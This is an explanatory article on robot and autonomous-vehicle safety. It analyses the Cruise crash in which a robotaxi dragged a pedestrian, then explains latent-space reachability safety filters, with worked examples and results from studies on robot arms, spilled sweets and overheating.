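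The car finally stopped because of the mismatch in wheel rotation, which its software classified as a vehicle fault. Quinn Emanuel's investigation indicates that the car could otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. Exponent describes the response to the fault as an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest, and Koopman reads the fault rules as calling for a gradual stop.

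The software apparently never combined these clues into an estimate of whether someone was under the car. The clues measure different things, so they can't be averaged like the camera and lidar distances earlier, but each one can change the odds. Suppose the chance of someone underneath starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If a jolt through the brakes is five times as likely with a person there as without, the odds become 5 to 99. If a leg-like shape beside the rear wheel is twenty times as likely, they become 100 to 99, or about 50%. Multiplying like this assumes that the clues are independent, which is only roughly true because one event can cause several of them.

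### How much doubt should keep a car still?

A car doesn't have to be sure that someone is underneath before it decides to stay where it is. Suppose that dragging a person is 100 times as bad as blocking a lane, and call the chance that someone is underneath *p*. Staying costs 1 in either case. Pulling over costs 100 × *p* on average. Staying is therefore better whenever

$$100p > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 1\%$$

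Both chances worked out above, 34% and 50%, far exceed this threshold. Many people would say dragging someone is much more than 100 times as bad, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%.

The threshold is higher where a stationary car is in danger. If stopping in a motorway lane carried a 2% chance of a crash as bad as dragging a pedestrian, the expected harm of staying would rise from 1 to 3, and the car should pull over unless *p* exceeded 3%. At a city junction with slow traffic, the original 1% is probably closer to the right threshold.

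A system can apply such a threshold only if its state estimate includes a measure of uncertainty. According to Exponent, Cruise's collision detection classified the impact as being on one side of the car, and the system chose its manoeuvre based on that classification. If a system reports "side impact" both when it is 99% sure and when it is 60% sure, the next step receives the same input in both cases.

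The car could also have waited for a remote operator's instructions. Cruise's operators in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal interview, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this because it was unable to interview the operators. Koopman argues that the car should have needed an operator's approval before it moved again. Even if the operator had taken half a minute to answer, the car would have blocked traffic only for that long.

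Cruise's taxis had repeatedly stalled in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and the company was heavily criticized for it. These stalls were false refusals of a kind, and Koopman suggests they may be why Cruise designed the car to move so soon after a collision. But a car that has just hit something is in a very different situation from one that has stalled at a confusing junction, and a rule that makes it wait after a collision would apply only rarely.

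### Two readings of the first impact

Cruise publicly stressed that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her". Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Exponent's comparison with human drivers partly supports the company. A driver typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed at least 1.1 seconds to brake to a stop. The Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so an ordinary driver would probably have hit her too.

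Koopman replies that a slow human is the wrong standard, because companies promote driverless cars by citing their better sensors and faster reactions. Exponent itself calculated that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked 0.78 seconds before impact, but it began braking only 0.25 seconds before.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because 0.78 seconds is also when she landed in the lane. The software would have had to command the brakes at that instant. With any delay, the car would still have hit her, though more slowly and perhaps with less injury.

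The case for braking when the Nissan hit her is much stronger. The Cruise car was then about 23 m from the point where it later struck her. Exponent's figures imply that it could have stopped in less than 6.6 m, including the delay in the brakes. Even if the software had taken a second to react, the car would have stopped about 9 m short of her. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with these distances.

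Koopman also objects to the car's earlier acceleration. Its speed more than doubled during the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane, because the network predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other precautions when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The woman did leave the lane in time, as predicted, but the higher speed left the car less time to react if something unexpected happened, as it did a few seconds later.

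Whether the car could have foreseen the first impact has little bearing on the dragging. By then it had already hit her, and recognizing that moving was dangerous did not require predicting an unusual chain of events. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Smith, who strongly criticizes how Cruise informed the public, also warns against reducing the crash to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because that leaves out the human driver who struck her and fled.

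### The recall and a similar fault at Zoox

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) locates the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over when it should stay still after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. According to Cruise, the car would have stayed still on 2 October with the updated software.

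The update changed what the car does after a collision. Cruise didn't announce any change to the prediction that didn't account for the Nissan or to the tracking that lost the woman before the impact.

Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is farther than a single car drives in its working life. If each of the 950 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have such a collision between once every two years and almost five times a year.

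The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the Cruise vehicle had tried to avoid the collision.

Four months later, another company's robotaxi lost track of a person lying next to it. A rider on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox vehicle in San Francisco and fell to the ground beside it. The vehicle started to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, explains that below 0.5 m/s the software could stop detecting a person on the ground at certain places right beside the vehicle, and the vehicle could then drive off. Zoox updated the software within two weeks. It considered losing track of a person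 this way highly unlikely while its vehicles were moving, though the Cruise car had lost track of its pedestrian at about 18 mph.

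## An arm that learns not to spill an open bag of sweets

Nobody can describe spilling an open bag of sweets in distances and map coordinates, as Cruise's engineers could describe where their car was supposed to stop. Whether the sweets fall out depends on how the bag folds, where the sweets lie inside it and how they slide over one another, and a robot arm's sensors measure none of this. But anyone can tell from a photograph of the table whether sweets have spilled.

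In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter that helps a robot arm avoid spilling an open bag of sweets. The filter uses camera recordings to learn how the bag responds to the arm's movements, and labelled images to learn what a spill looks like. It then computes which situations end in a spill whatever the arm does next, and overrides the arm before it reaches one. They call it a latent safety filter because it works with latent states. It builds on reachability analysis, an older method that assumes exact equations.

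### Computing the unsafe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the unsafe set from the failure set. The method is named after the differential equation it solves when time is continuous. The equation is simpler for a robot that acts in short steps.

An engineer first chooses a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative for states $s$ in the failure set and positive for states outside it. For collisions, the margin is usually the distance to the obstacle's edge. The margin describes only the current state, so the method adds a value function $V(s)$. This is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it starts in $s$ and always acts as well as possible. The unsafe set consists of the states where $V(s)$ is negative.

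The value function satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

Here $a$ is an action, and the world model $f$ gives the state $f(s,a)$ that follows when the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$. The maximum picks the action with the best future, and the minimum keeps the worse of that future and the present margin. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by collecting rewards, later rewards can make up for an earlier mistake. The minimum prevents this, so once the sweets are on the table, the run counts as a failure even if the arm then puts the bag down gently.

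Solving the equation also gives the backup action, which is the one that achieves the maximum. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. It allows the action if that state's value is positive and otherwise takes the backup action. Engineers call this kind of filter least restrictive because it interferes only when the machine is about to enter the unsafe set.

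### A car that can't brake

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car, where they could also compute the exact answer. The car always drives at 1 m/s, either straight or turning left or right at 1.25 radians per second, and it must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. Its state is its two position coordinates and its heading.

Dividing the speed by the turn rate gives a turning radius of 1/1.25 = 0.8 m. Suppose the car is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle from a distance $d$. If it turns as hard as it can, it follows a circle whose centre is 0.8 m to its side. By Pythagoras, that point is $\sqrt{d^2 + 0.8^2}$ from the obstacle's centre. The car misses the obstacle if this distance is at least the sum of the two radii, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m:

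$$d \geq \sqrt{1.3^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 1.02 \text{ m}$$

If the car gets any closer, it can't avoid hitting the obstacle, even though it may still be half a metre from the obstacle's edge. The table gives the margin, which is the distance to the edge, and the value at four distances.

| Distance from the centre | Margin now | Value (smallest margin to come) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.40 m |
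| 1.2 m | 0.7 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m | −0.10 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | −0.30 m |

The margin is positive in all four rows, so a check for the failure set alone would find nothing wrong at 0.9 m.

The filter has to act slightly earlier. At 1.05 m, the margin is 0.55 m. One time step of 0.05 s straight ahead would bring the car to 1.00 m, where the value is about −0.02. Turning at once, in either direction, keeps the value at about 0.02 if the car follows a smooth curve. The equation therefore gives

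$$V = \min\{0.55,\ \max\{0.02, -0.02, 0.02\}\} = 0.02$$

The car can still avoid the obstacle, but only if it turns now. If the driver tries to go straight, the filter turns the car instead. A car at the same spot but heading away from the obstacle could safely take any action.

A computer can solve this problem by dividing the possible states into a grid and applying the equation to every cell until the values stop changing. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses 50 grid points for each of the three numbers in the state of a similar car, which makes 125,000 cells. Each additional number multiplies the number of cells by 50. A grid is therefore infeasible for a latent state, which has 544 numbers in Nakamura and colleagues' version of the car task.

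### Learning each part from recordings

The latent safety filter keeps the Bellman equation but learns everything that an engineer would otherwise have to supply:

| Exact method | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|
| Known state $s$ | An encoder network turns camera images into a latent state $z$ |
| Equations of motion $f$ | A transition model predicts the next latent state |
| Margin function $\ell$ | A classifier scores latent states, using labelled images |
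| Values on a grid | A network estimates the value of each latent state |

The encoder and the transition model together make up the world model. Nakamura and colleagues used two designs, both common in robotics.

For the simulations, they used a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Its latent state has a memory part, which the network updates at every step, and a random part, which lets the model represent several possible outcomes of one action. During training, the transition model has to guess the random part before the next image arrives, and the encoder then works it out with the image. A third network, the decoder, tries to redraw the image from the latent state. Seo and Bajcsy write the quantity that training maximises as

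$$\sum_t \Big[\log \mathcal{G}(o_t \mid z_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{E}(z_t \mid o_{\leq t}) \,\|\, f_z(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the decoder $\mathcal{G}$ to reconstruct the image $o_t$ well. The second penalises the difference between the latent state that the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ produces and the one that the transition model $f_z$ predicts. Without the first term, the model could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state.

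The experiment with the real arm used DINO-WM, a world model that avoids this problem in another way. Its encoder is DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of pictures, and it stays unchanged while the world model is trained. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers, so one image becomes 98,304 numbers. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, receives these descriptions for the last three frames, along with the arm's position and actions, and predicts the descriptions for the next frame. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and what DINOv2 computes from the real next frame.

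The classifier replaces the margin function. People label images as safe or failed, and training pushes the scores of safe images above a small positive number and the scores of failed images below the negative of that number. For the bag, the lead author went through 1,300 recordings and marked the frame where a spill first became visible, which took about 2.5 hours. Writing a formula to detect spilled sweets would have taken far longer, if that is possible at all.

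The value function needs a change to the Bellman equation before a network can learn it. If the margin always lies between −1 and 1, a function that gives −1 everywhere satisfies the original equation, because the minimum of the margin and −1 is −1. That function would declare every state unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which mixes in a little of the present margin:

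$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\right\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's possible next latent states $z'$. With $\gamma$ below 1, the false solution no longer satisfies the equation wherever the margin is above −1. According to *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), the discounted equation has exactly one solution, which approaches the original value function as $\gamma$ approaches 1. According to the same paper, $\gamma$ can stand for the probability that a run continues for another step. Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.9999, which corresponds to an average run of 10,000 steps, or about 11 minutes at the arm's 15 steps per second.

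One network learns the value function for the arm, and another, the backup policy, learns which action keeps the value highest. Both train only on rollouts inside the world model, so this stage spills no real sweets. Each rollout starts from a recorded image. In the car experiment, the researchers ended rollouts after 25 steps because longer ones could drift into latent states unlike any in the data.

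When the arm is running, the transition model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If the value of that state is 0.3 or less, the backup policy takes over. The threshold could in theory be zero, but setting it at 0.3 allows for errors in the networks.

### How close the car came to the exact solution

For the car, the researchers recorded 2,000 drives with random steering. The filter's only inputs were a small image of the scene and the car's heading. The researchers compared its outputs with the exact grid solution, and also trained a second filter that received the true state and equations of motion.

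| | Latent filter | Filter with true state |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Unsafe states judged safe (share of all states) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe states judged unsafe (share of all states) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Starts from which the backup policy avoided the obstacle | 240 of 250 | 246 of 250 |

The image-based filter did almost as well overall and made fewer dangerous errors, but more false refusals. In the last row, the exact solution would have avoided the obstacle every time, so the latent filter's backup policy failed in 4% of cases where a collision was avoidable.

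This training data was nearly ideal because it included every kind of turn from many positions. In another experiment, the researchers left out all right turns, and the resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That error was cautious, but missing data can also lead a filter to classify unsafe states as safe, since a world model trained without any spills would have no basis for predicting one. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the recordings must include some failures.

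### Blocks that may lean but not fall

In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. An ordinary collision check would not work here because it would forbid the contact that the task requires.

In one failed run, the value function was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks had just begun to tip. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen and it was too late for the arm to prevent it.

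The researchers then ran the task from 50 random starting positions. The unfiltered policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled some. The researchers also tried SQRL, an earlier method that estimates each action's risk of failure and rejects actions whose risk is above a chosen limit.

| | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
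| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter cut the number of failures from 18 to 10 without leaving any run unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues argue that it is less sensitive to its settings than SQRL, but their evidence is weak because they give results for only one threshold of their own filter.

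### The real arm and the bag

For the real task, a Franka arm with one camera on its wrist and another facing it handled an open bag of Skittles. Of the 1,300 training recordings, 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed the arm picking up the bag without spilling any sweets, and 150 showed it spilling some.

An operator then controlled the arm remotely while the filter checked every command. When the operator gripped the bag's closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter stopped the lift. When the operator moved the bag from side to side by the same end, the filter only slowed the movement. The filter did not intervene when the operator made a similar lift while gripping the bag's open end and so holding it shut.

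The researchers also tested two policies that had learned from human demonstrations, one of which they made dangerous on purpose. Its 100 demonstrations showed people lifting the bag by the closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so that nothing fell out. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those spills lost a single sweet each, and the fourth lost 24% of the contents.

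With so few runs, the filtered policy's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The drop in how much it spilled is perhaps more convincing. The other policy, which had learned from careful demonstrations, lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter. This suggests that the filter makes few false refusals, at least for one good way of lifting the bag.

### New colours, new sweets

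All the training recordings showed a red Skittles bag on a wooden table. To test the filter in other conditions, the researchers replayed a recorded lift known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with a green bag, with a purple bag and with a black cloth over the table. It failed with two of the three kinds of M&M's bag tested. With one of these, the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the sweets fell, but too late to prevent the spill.

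The M&M's bags were stiffer and papery, and their contents differed in weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 recognises all of these objects as bags of sweets, so a new colour hardly changes the latent state. But the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the system could still estimate the state of the new bags but not reliably predict how they would move. Recognising the new bags as familiar may even have made matters worse, because the system then had little sign that its predictions no longer applied.

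The paper's project page (2025) also shows failures under familiar conditions. In the block simulation, the filter sometimes allowed an unsafe action, probably because the world model mispredicted its result. On the real arm, one or two sweets occasionally slipped out, which the researchers attribute largely to the cameras not seeing where the sweets lay inside the bag. A worse spill happened when neither camera could see the bag's opening. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that latent filters rely on the latent state containing whatever matters for safety. That assumption fails when the opening is hidden.

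### What the guarantee covers

The exact method mathematically guarantees that a machine that starts outside the unsafe set stays out of the failure set while the filter is on. But the guarantee requires the true state, a correct world model and a value function without errors. The latent filter uses learned approximations of all three, and of the failure set.

Even a perfect solution of the latent equation would guarantee safety only in the model's representation of the world. If the model predicts that a stiff bag will sag like a soft one, the filter can misjudge which actions would spill the real bag. *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that such errors can spread from the world model into the value function. Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation has no formal assurances. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) likewise describes such filters as empirical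 safeguards.

A proof about latent states can carry over to the real machine, but only with extra margins. Mootz and colleagues describe two margins, one for the error of the transition model and one for how much safety can vary between real situations that share a latent state. Computing either margin requires the true state, which nobody has for a bag of sweets.

A statistical guarantee is easier to get. Suppose engineers collect 99 unsafe actions that weren't used in training, and the filter gives each a risk score. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. The chance that it accepts a new unsafe action is then at most 5%. This technique, called conformal calibration, works with any latent state and even with a poor classifier, though a poor one will usually refuse more safe actions. But the guarantee assumes that new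 unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the 99, so it wouldn't cover bags of M&M's if the threshold was set with bags of Skittles.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

The arm has to pick up the bag as well as keep the sweets inside. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) measured how often it kept the sweets in but failed to pick up the bag, using a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways of lifting it. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

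| | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Filter that switches to the backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Filter that corrects the action | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but didn't increase the number of safe lifts. Its backup policy moves the arm away from danger as strongly as it can, without regard to the task. When the task policy regains control, it may try the same bad lift again.

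The correcting filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that doesn't reduce the safety margin too quickly. For example, if the best available action would keep the value 0.40 above the threshold, a filter with a setting of 0.85 accepts any action that keeps it at least 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34 above. The filter can compare about 7,600 candidates in 10 ms. In the trials, it often steered the arm towards a safer grip, and the policy then finished the lift by itself.

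This requires a value function whose score falls gradually as danger approaches. An ordinary classifier gives nearly the same high score to every image without a spill, so all actions look equally good until the last moment. The researchers therefore penalised sudden changes in the score during training, which reduced the largest jumps by 86% in a car simulation. They also trained the value function on the task policy's movements, because a backup policy that rarely grasps the bag provides little data on what happens when the bag is grasped.

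Seo and Bajcsy address another weakness of the latent equation, which averages over possible outcomes. Suppose a lift has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a value of 0.5 and a 10% chance of leading to one with a value of −1. The average is 0.35, which passes a threshold of 0.3, although one lift in ten ends in a spill. Their filter instead judges each action by its worst plausible outcome. On a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed at random, this reduced failures from 11.4% to 3.8% of runs, but the share of safe states that the filter judged unsafe rose from 0.6% to 3.7%. On a real arm, their approach reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

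### Choosing what to forbid while the robot is running

The original filter protects against only one kind of failure, and engineers have to train a new value function for each additional kind. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains a single filter that takes an image of the forbidden outcome as input. Given a photograph of sweets in one corner of the table, for example, the filter lets the arm sweep them anywhere else. The filter measures how similar the current latent state is to the photograph's. It learns this measure from images labelled with the objects' positions, because raw similarity between latent states predicted danger poorly. In 30 real sweeping runs with various forbidden regions, the objects came closer than the permitted distance less than 2% of the time. The method assumes that the forbidden image resembles something in the world model's training data.

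Written instructions would be more convenient than photographs. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". In a simulated pick-and-place task, it reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46% when it worked from camera images. In a wiping task, it reduced them only from 84% to 72%. The instruction did affect the filter's behavior, since in the first task it let the arm touch an unmentioned object far more often than a forbidden one. But it still allowed collisions in almost half of the pick-and-place runs, so it isn't ready to protect fragile objects.

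Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether models trained on images and text could take over the labelling of failures, an idea from the original bag experiment. They gave eleven such models 250 images with a failure and 250 without. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures, and two recognised none. Newer models may well do better, but the filter learns to treat a spill as safe if the label misses it.

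## A robot on a hot plate: hazards the sensors do not show

Correct labels don't help a filter much if the harm doesn't appear in its images. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, trained a latent safety filter for a simulated robot that must not overheat. With ordinary colour images, the filter learned to keep the robot still on a hot plate. The robot overheated there, but the images would have shown the burn only if it had left the plate.

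### A burn that shows only afterwards

The robot is a small vehicle on a flat surface with a round hot plate in the middle. It warms up on the plate and cools down elsewhere. Its heat ranges from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.8 counts as a failure.

Kim and colleagues recorded 4,000 random drives with two simulated cameras. In the infrared images, the vehicle looks brighter as it gets hotter. The colour images don't show its heat while it is on the plate, but an overheated vehicle looks burnt once it leaves, even after it has cooled. The researchers compare this to toast whose burnt side is visible only after someone turns it over.

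They trained one filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images, using the same method as for the bag of sweets. The labels for both filters came from the simulator's true heat value, so they were correct. The vehicle then started on the plate, cool and at rest, with enough time to get away. With infrared, the filter's backup policy accelerated the vehicle and steered it off the plate before it overheated. With colour images alone, the vehicle stayed where it was.

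Staying really is the better choice inside the colour-only model, because the filter rates each action by the lowest safety margin it expects from then on. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.5 to any picture of the vehicle on the plate and −0.5 to a picture of a burnt vehicle. If the vehicle stays, no picture will ever show a burn, so the value of staying is 0.5. If it leaves, the model has to guess whether a burn will appear, because it doesn't know how hot the vehicle is. With a 40% chance of a burn, the value of leaving is

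$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.1$$

These invented numbers illustrate how the filter can favour the one action that is certain to end badly. The model correctly predicted that the colour images would show no burn, so comparing predicted images with real ones would not have exposed the problem.

If the vehicle is known to have been cold when it drove onto the plate, a system with memory can estimate its heat from the time since then, much as a Kalman filter estimates speed from positions. But the recorded drives started at random temperatures, which a few frames don't reveal. Given five frames, the colour-only model still classified 10.4% of all test states as unsafe when they were safe, and 1.3% as safe when they were unsafe. With infrared, these figures fell to 2.6% and 0.2%.

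An error rate of 1.3% on random drives may understate the risk, because a backup policy, like a planner, tends to pick states that the model rates too highly.

### How much an image reveals about danger

Kim and colleagues suggest checking the sensors before building a filter on them. Their score measures how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

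Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the safety label $Y$, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the image $X$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A score of 0 means the image gives no information about the label, and a score of 1 means it fully determines the label. The researchers estimated the score with a simple classifier, so the true value could be higher.

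In the simulation, colour images scored 0.18 and infrared images 0.91. The gap looks much smaller when measured by ordinary accuracy, at 86% against 98%. If 28% of states are unsafe, as in one of the study's tests, a classifier that labels every state "safe" is right 72% of the time without using any information about the state.

### A pan of wax

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a real arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate. The task policy kept the pan there, so the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. They had recorded 180 remote-controlled runs with a colour camera and an infrared camera, and used the infrared images to label the failures. They tested each of the three filters 20 times.

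| Images used while running | Images the model learned to redraw | Pan lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 runs |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 runs |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 runs |

A filter can detect danger early and still take the wrong action. The colour-only filter did not underestimate the risk from the wax. In a test on recorded data, it missed almost no real failures and wrongly judged 13% of states unsafe. But it rarely lifted the pan, because its model wrongly predicted that lifting would end in failure, and the backup policy had therefore learned not to lift.

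### Training with a sensor the robot won't have

The researchers propose the third filter in the table for robots deployed without an infrared camera. According to the project page for *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, fitting every robot with a full set of sensors may not be feasible. The encoder therefore receives only colour images, but during training the decoder has to reconstruct the infrared images as well. It can do this only if the latent state includes an estimate of the heat.

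This can't add anything to the colour images, which scored only 0.15 with this model's encoder, so the improvement must come from what the model learned about how wax heats up and how lifting the pan affects the heating. With five frames of history, the model judged 7.7% of states unsafe when they were safe, down from 13%.

Without infrared images, the filter still couldn't detect when the wax was about to overheat. Its timing varied widely and it tended to intervene too early, whereas with infrared images it intervened just before the limit. I also expect the colour-only filter to perform poorly on a hotter plate than the one in the recordings, because its estimate would probably follow the usual heating rate, while an infrared camera would measure the faster heating.

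Simulators contain the exact state, so they make it easy to train with information the robot's sensors do not provide. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train one world model on the robot's observations and another on the simulator's true state, then deploy only the first. They argue that agents trained without the extra information tend to underestimate future risks.

Some harms are visible when they happen but hard to predict from camera images alone. In a later version of their study, Kim and colleagues had an arm handle an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show spilled rice but not whether there was any in the bottle, which touch sensors could help detect. The researchers calibrated a camera-only filter and a filter with touch to let through at most 12% of the actions that cause a spill. To meet that limit, the camera-only filter had to refuse any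 action with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch had to refuse only those at 24% or more.

### What the encoder discards

An extra sensor doesn't help if the encoder discards what it measures. Mootz and colleagues distinguish this problem from missing sensor data with two observations. If two situations produce the same sensor readings, they also produce the same latent state. If they share a latent state, any filter that reads only that state and the proposed action must make the same decision about that action in both. A second encoder can recover what the first one lacks only if that information is in the readings.

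Both problems occurred in the Cruise crash. The lidars couldn't detect a person under the car, and the software didn't use the camera images that showed the woman's legs.

Losing information does not always cause prediction error. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track ending 2 m to either side of the centre. The latent state contains the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, but nothing about the cart. In one run the cart starts at rest in the centre, and in another it starts 1.5 m to one side, moving at 0.5 m/s. The pole moves identically in both, so the latent states and the model's errors are identical too. But the cart leaves the track at opposite ends, after 9 seconds in one run and 1.8 seconds in the other. A monitor that reads only the latent states and the actions could not have warned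 of either exit.

The encoder in the ball-and-block maze similarly discarded information about the block. Its input included two camera images that showed the block, but moving the block had almost no effect on the latent state. The median distance between the latent states of paired scenes was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between those of unrelated scenes.

This world model comes from Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. Its encoder is trained to produce latent states that another network can predict, rather than to redraw images. Toso and colleagues prove that such training can reach a perfect score even when the encoder drops information a controller needs, such as the part of the motion that grows out of control unless corrected. They therefore added a second training task, in which a network infers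 from the first and last latent states which actions the machine took in between. In a simulated balancing task, this raised a simple controller's success rate from 0% to 100%.

The second task trains the encoder to keep information about whatever the actions can change. No push moves the block, so this task does not directly train the encoder to record it. That may be why the block disappeared from the encoding, though neither paper tests this explanation. Recording the block would help predict the ball's motion when the two collide, but apparently that wasn't enough to make the encoder keep it.

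### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

Mootz and colleagues measure how many false refusals a latent state forces on a filter. They use recorded transitions, each with a state, an action and an outcome that is either safe or a hazard. Two transitions almost never have exactly the same latent state and action, so they group similar ones into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

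Suppose there are 100 safe transitions and 10 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards | Decision if no hazard may pass | Safe transitions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 0 | Accept | 0 |
| B | 25 | 0 | Accept | 0 |
| C | 18 | 1 | Refuse | 18 |
| D | 12 | 9 | Refuse | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | | 30 |

The overlap is 30%, so a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30 of the 100 safe transitions to stop every recorded hazard. Most of these refusals are due to the single hazard in cell C. If the engineers let that hazard pass, false refusals would fall to 12%, but the filter would miss a tenth of the hazards.

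The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so overlap is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the 30% is not a lower limit for every filter.

### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs for the ball-and-block maze:

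- **Classifier only.** The world model trains without safety labels and then stays fixed. The labels train only a classifier that reads its latent state.
- **Joint training.** The world model also has to predict the safety labels while it trains, so they can influence what its encoder keeps.
- **Separate safety encoder.** The world model stays fixed and continues to serve the planner. A second encoder, trained only for safety, reads the same images and the ball's position and velocity, and supplies the filter.

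The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked. The planner was the same for all three.

| | Classifier only | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Paired scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
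| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall and 11% in a collision with the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the overall share of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other two filters, I suspect partly because those filters often stopped the ball altogether.

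The classifier-only filter met its 2% limit but still accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Most hazards in the maze come from the walls, which never move, so a filter can meet an average limit without detecting the block at all. Across 600 pairs of scenes, the classifier-only filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. In each of those 116 pairs, the action would let the ball hit the block in one of the two scenes.

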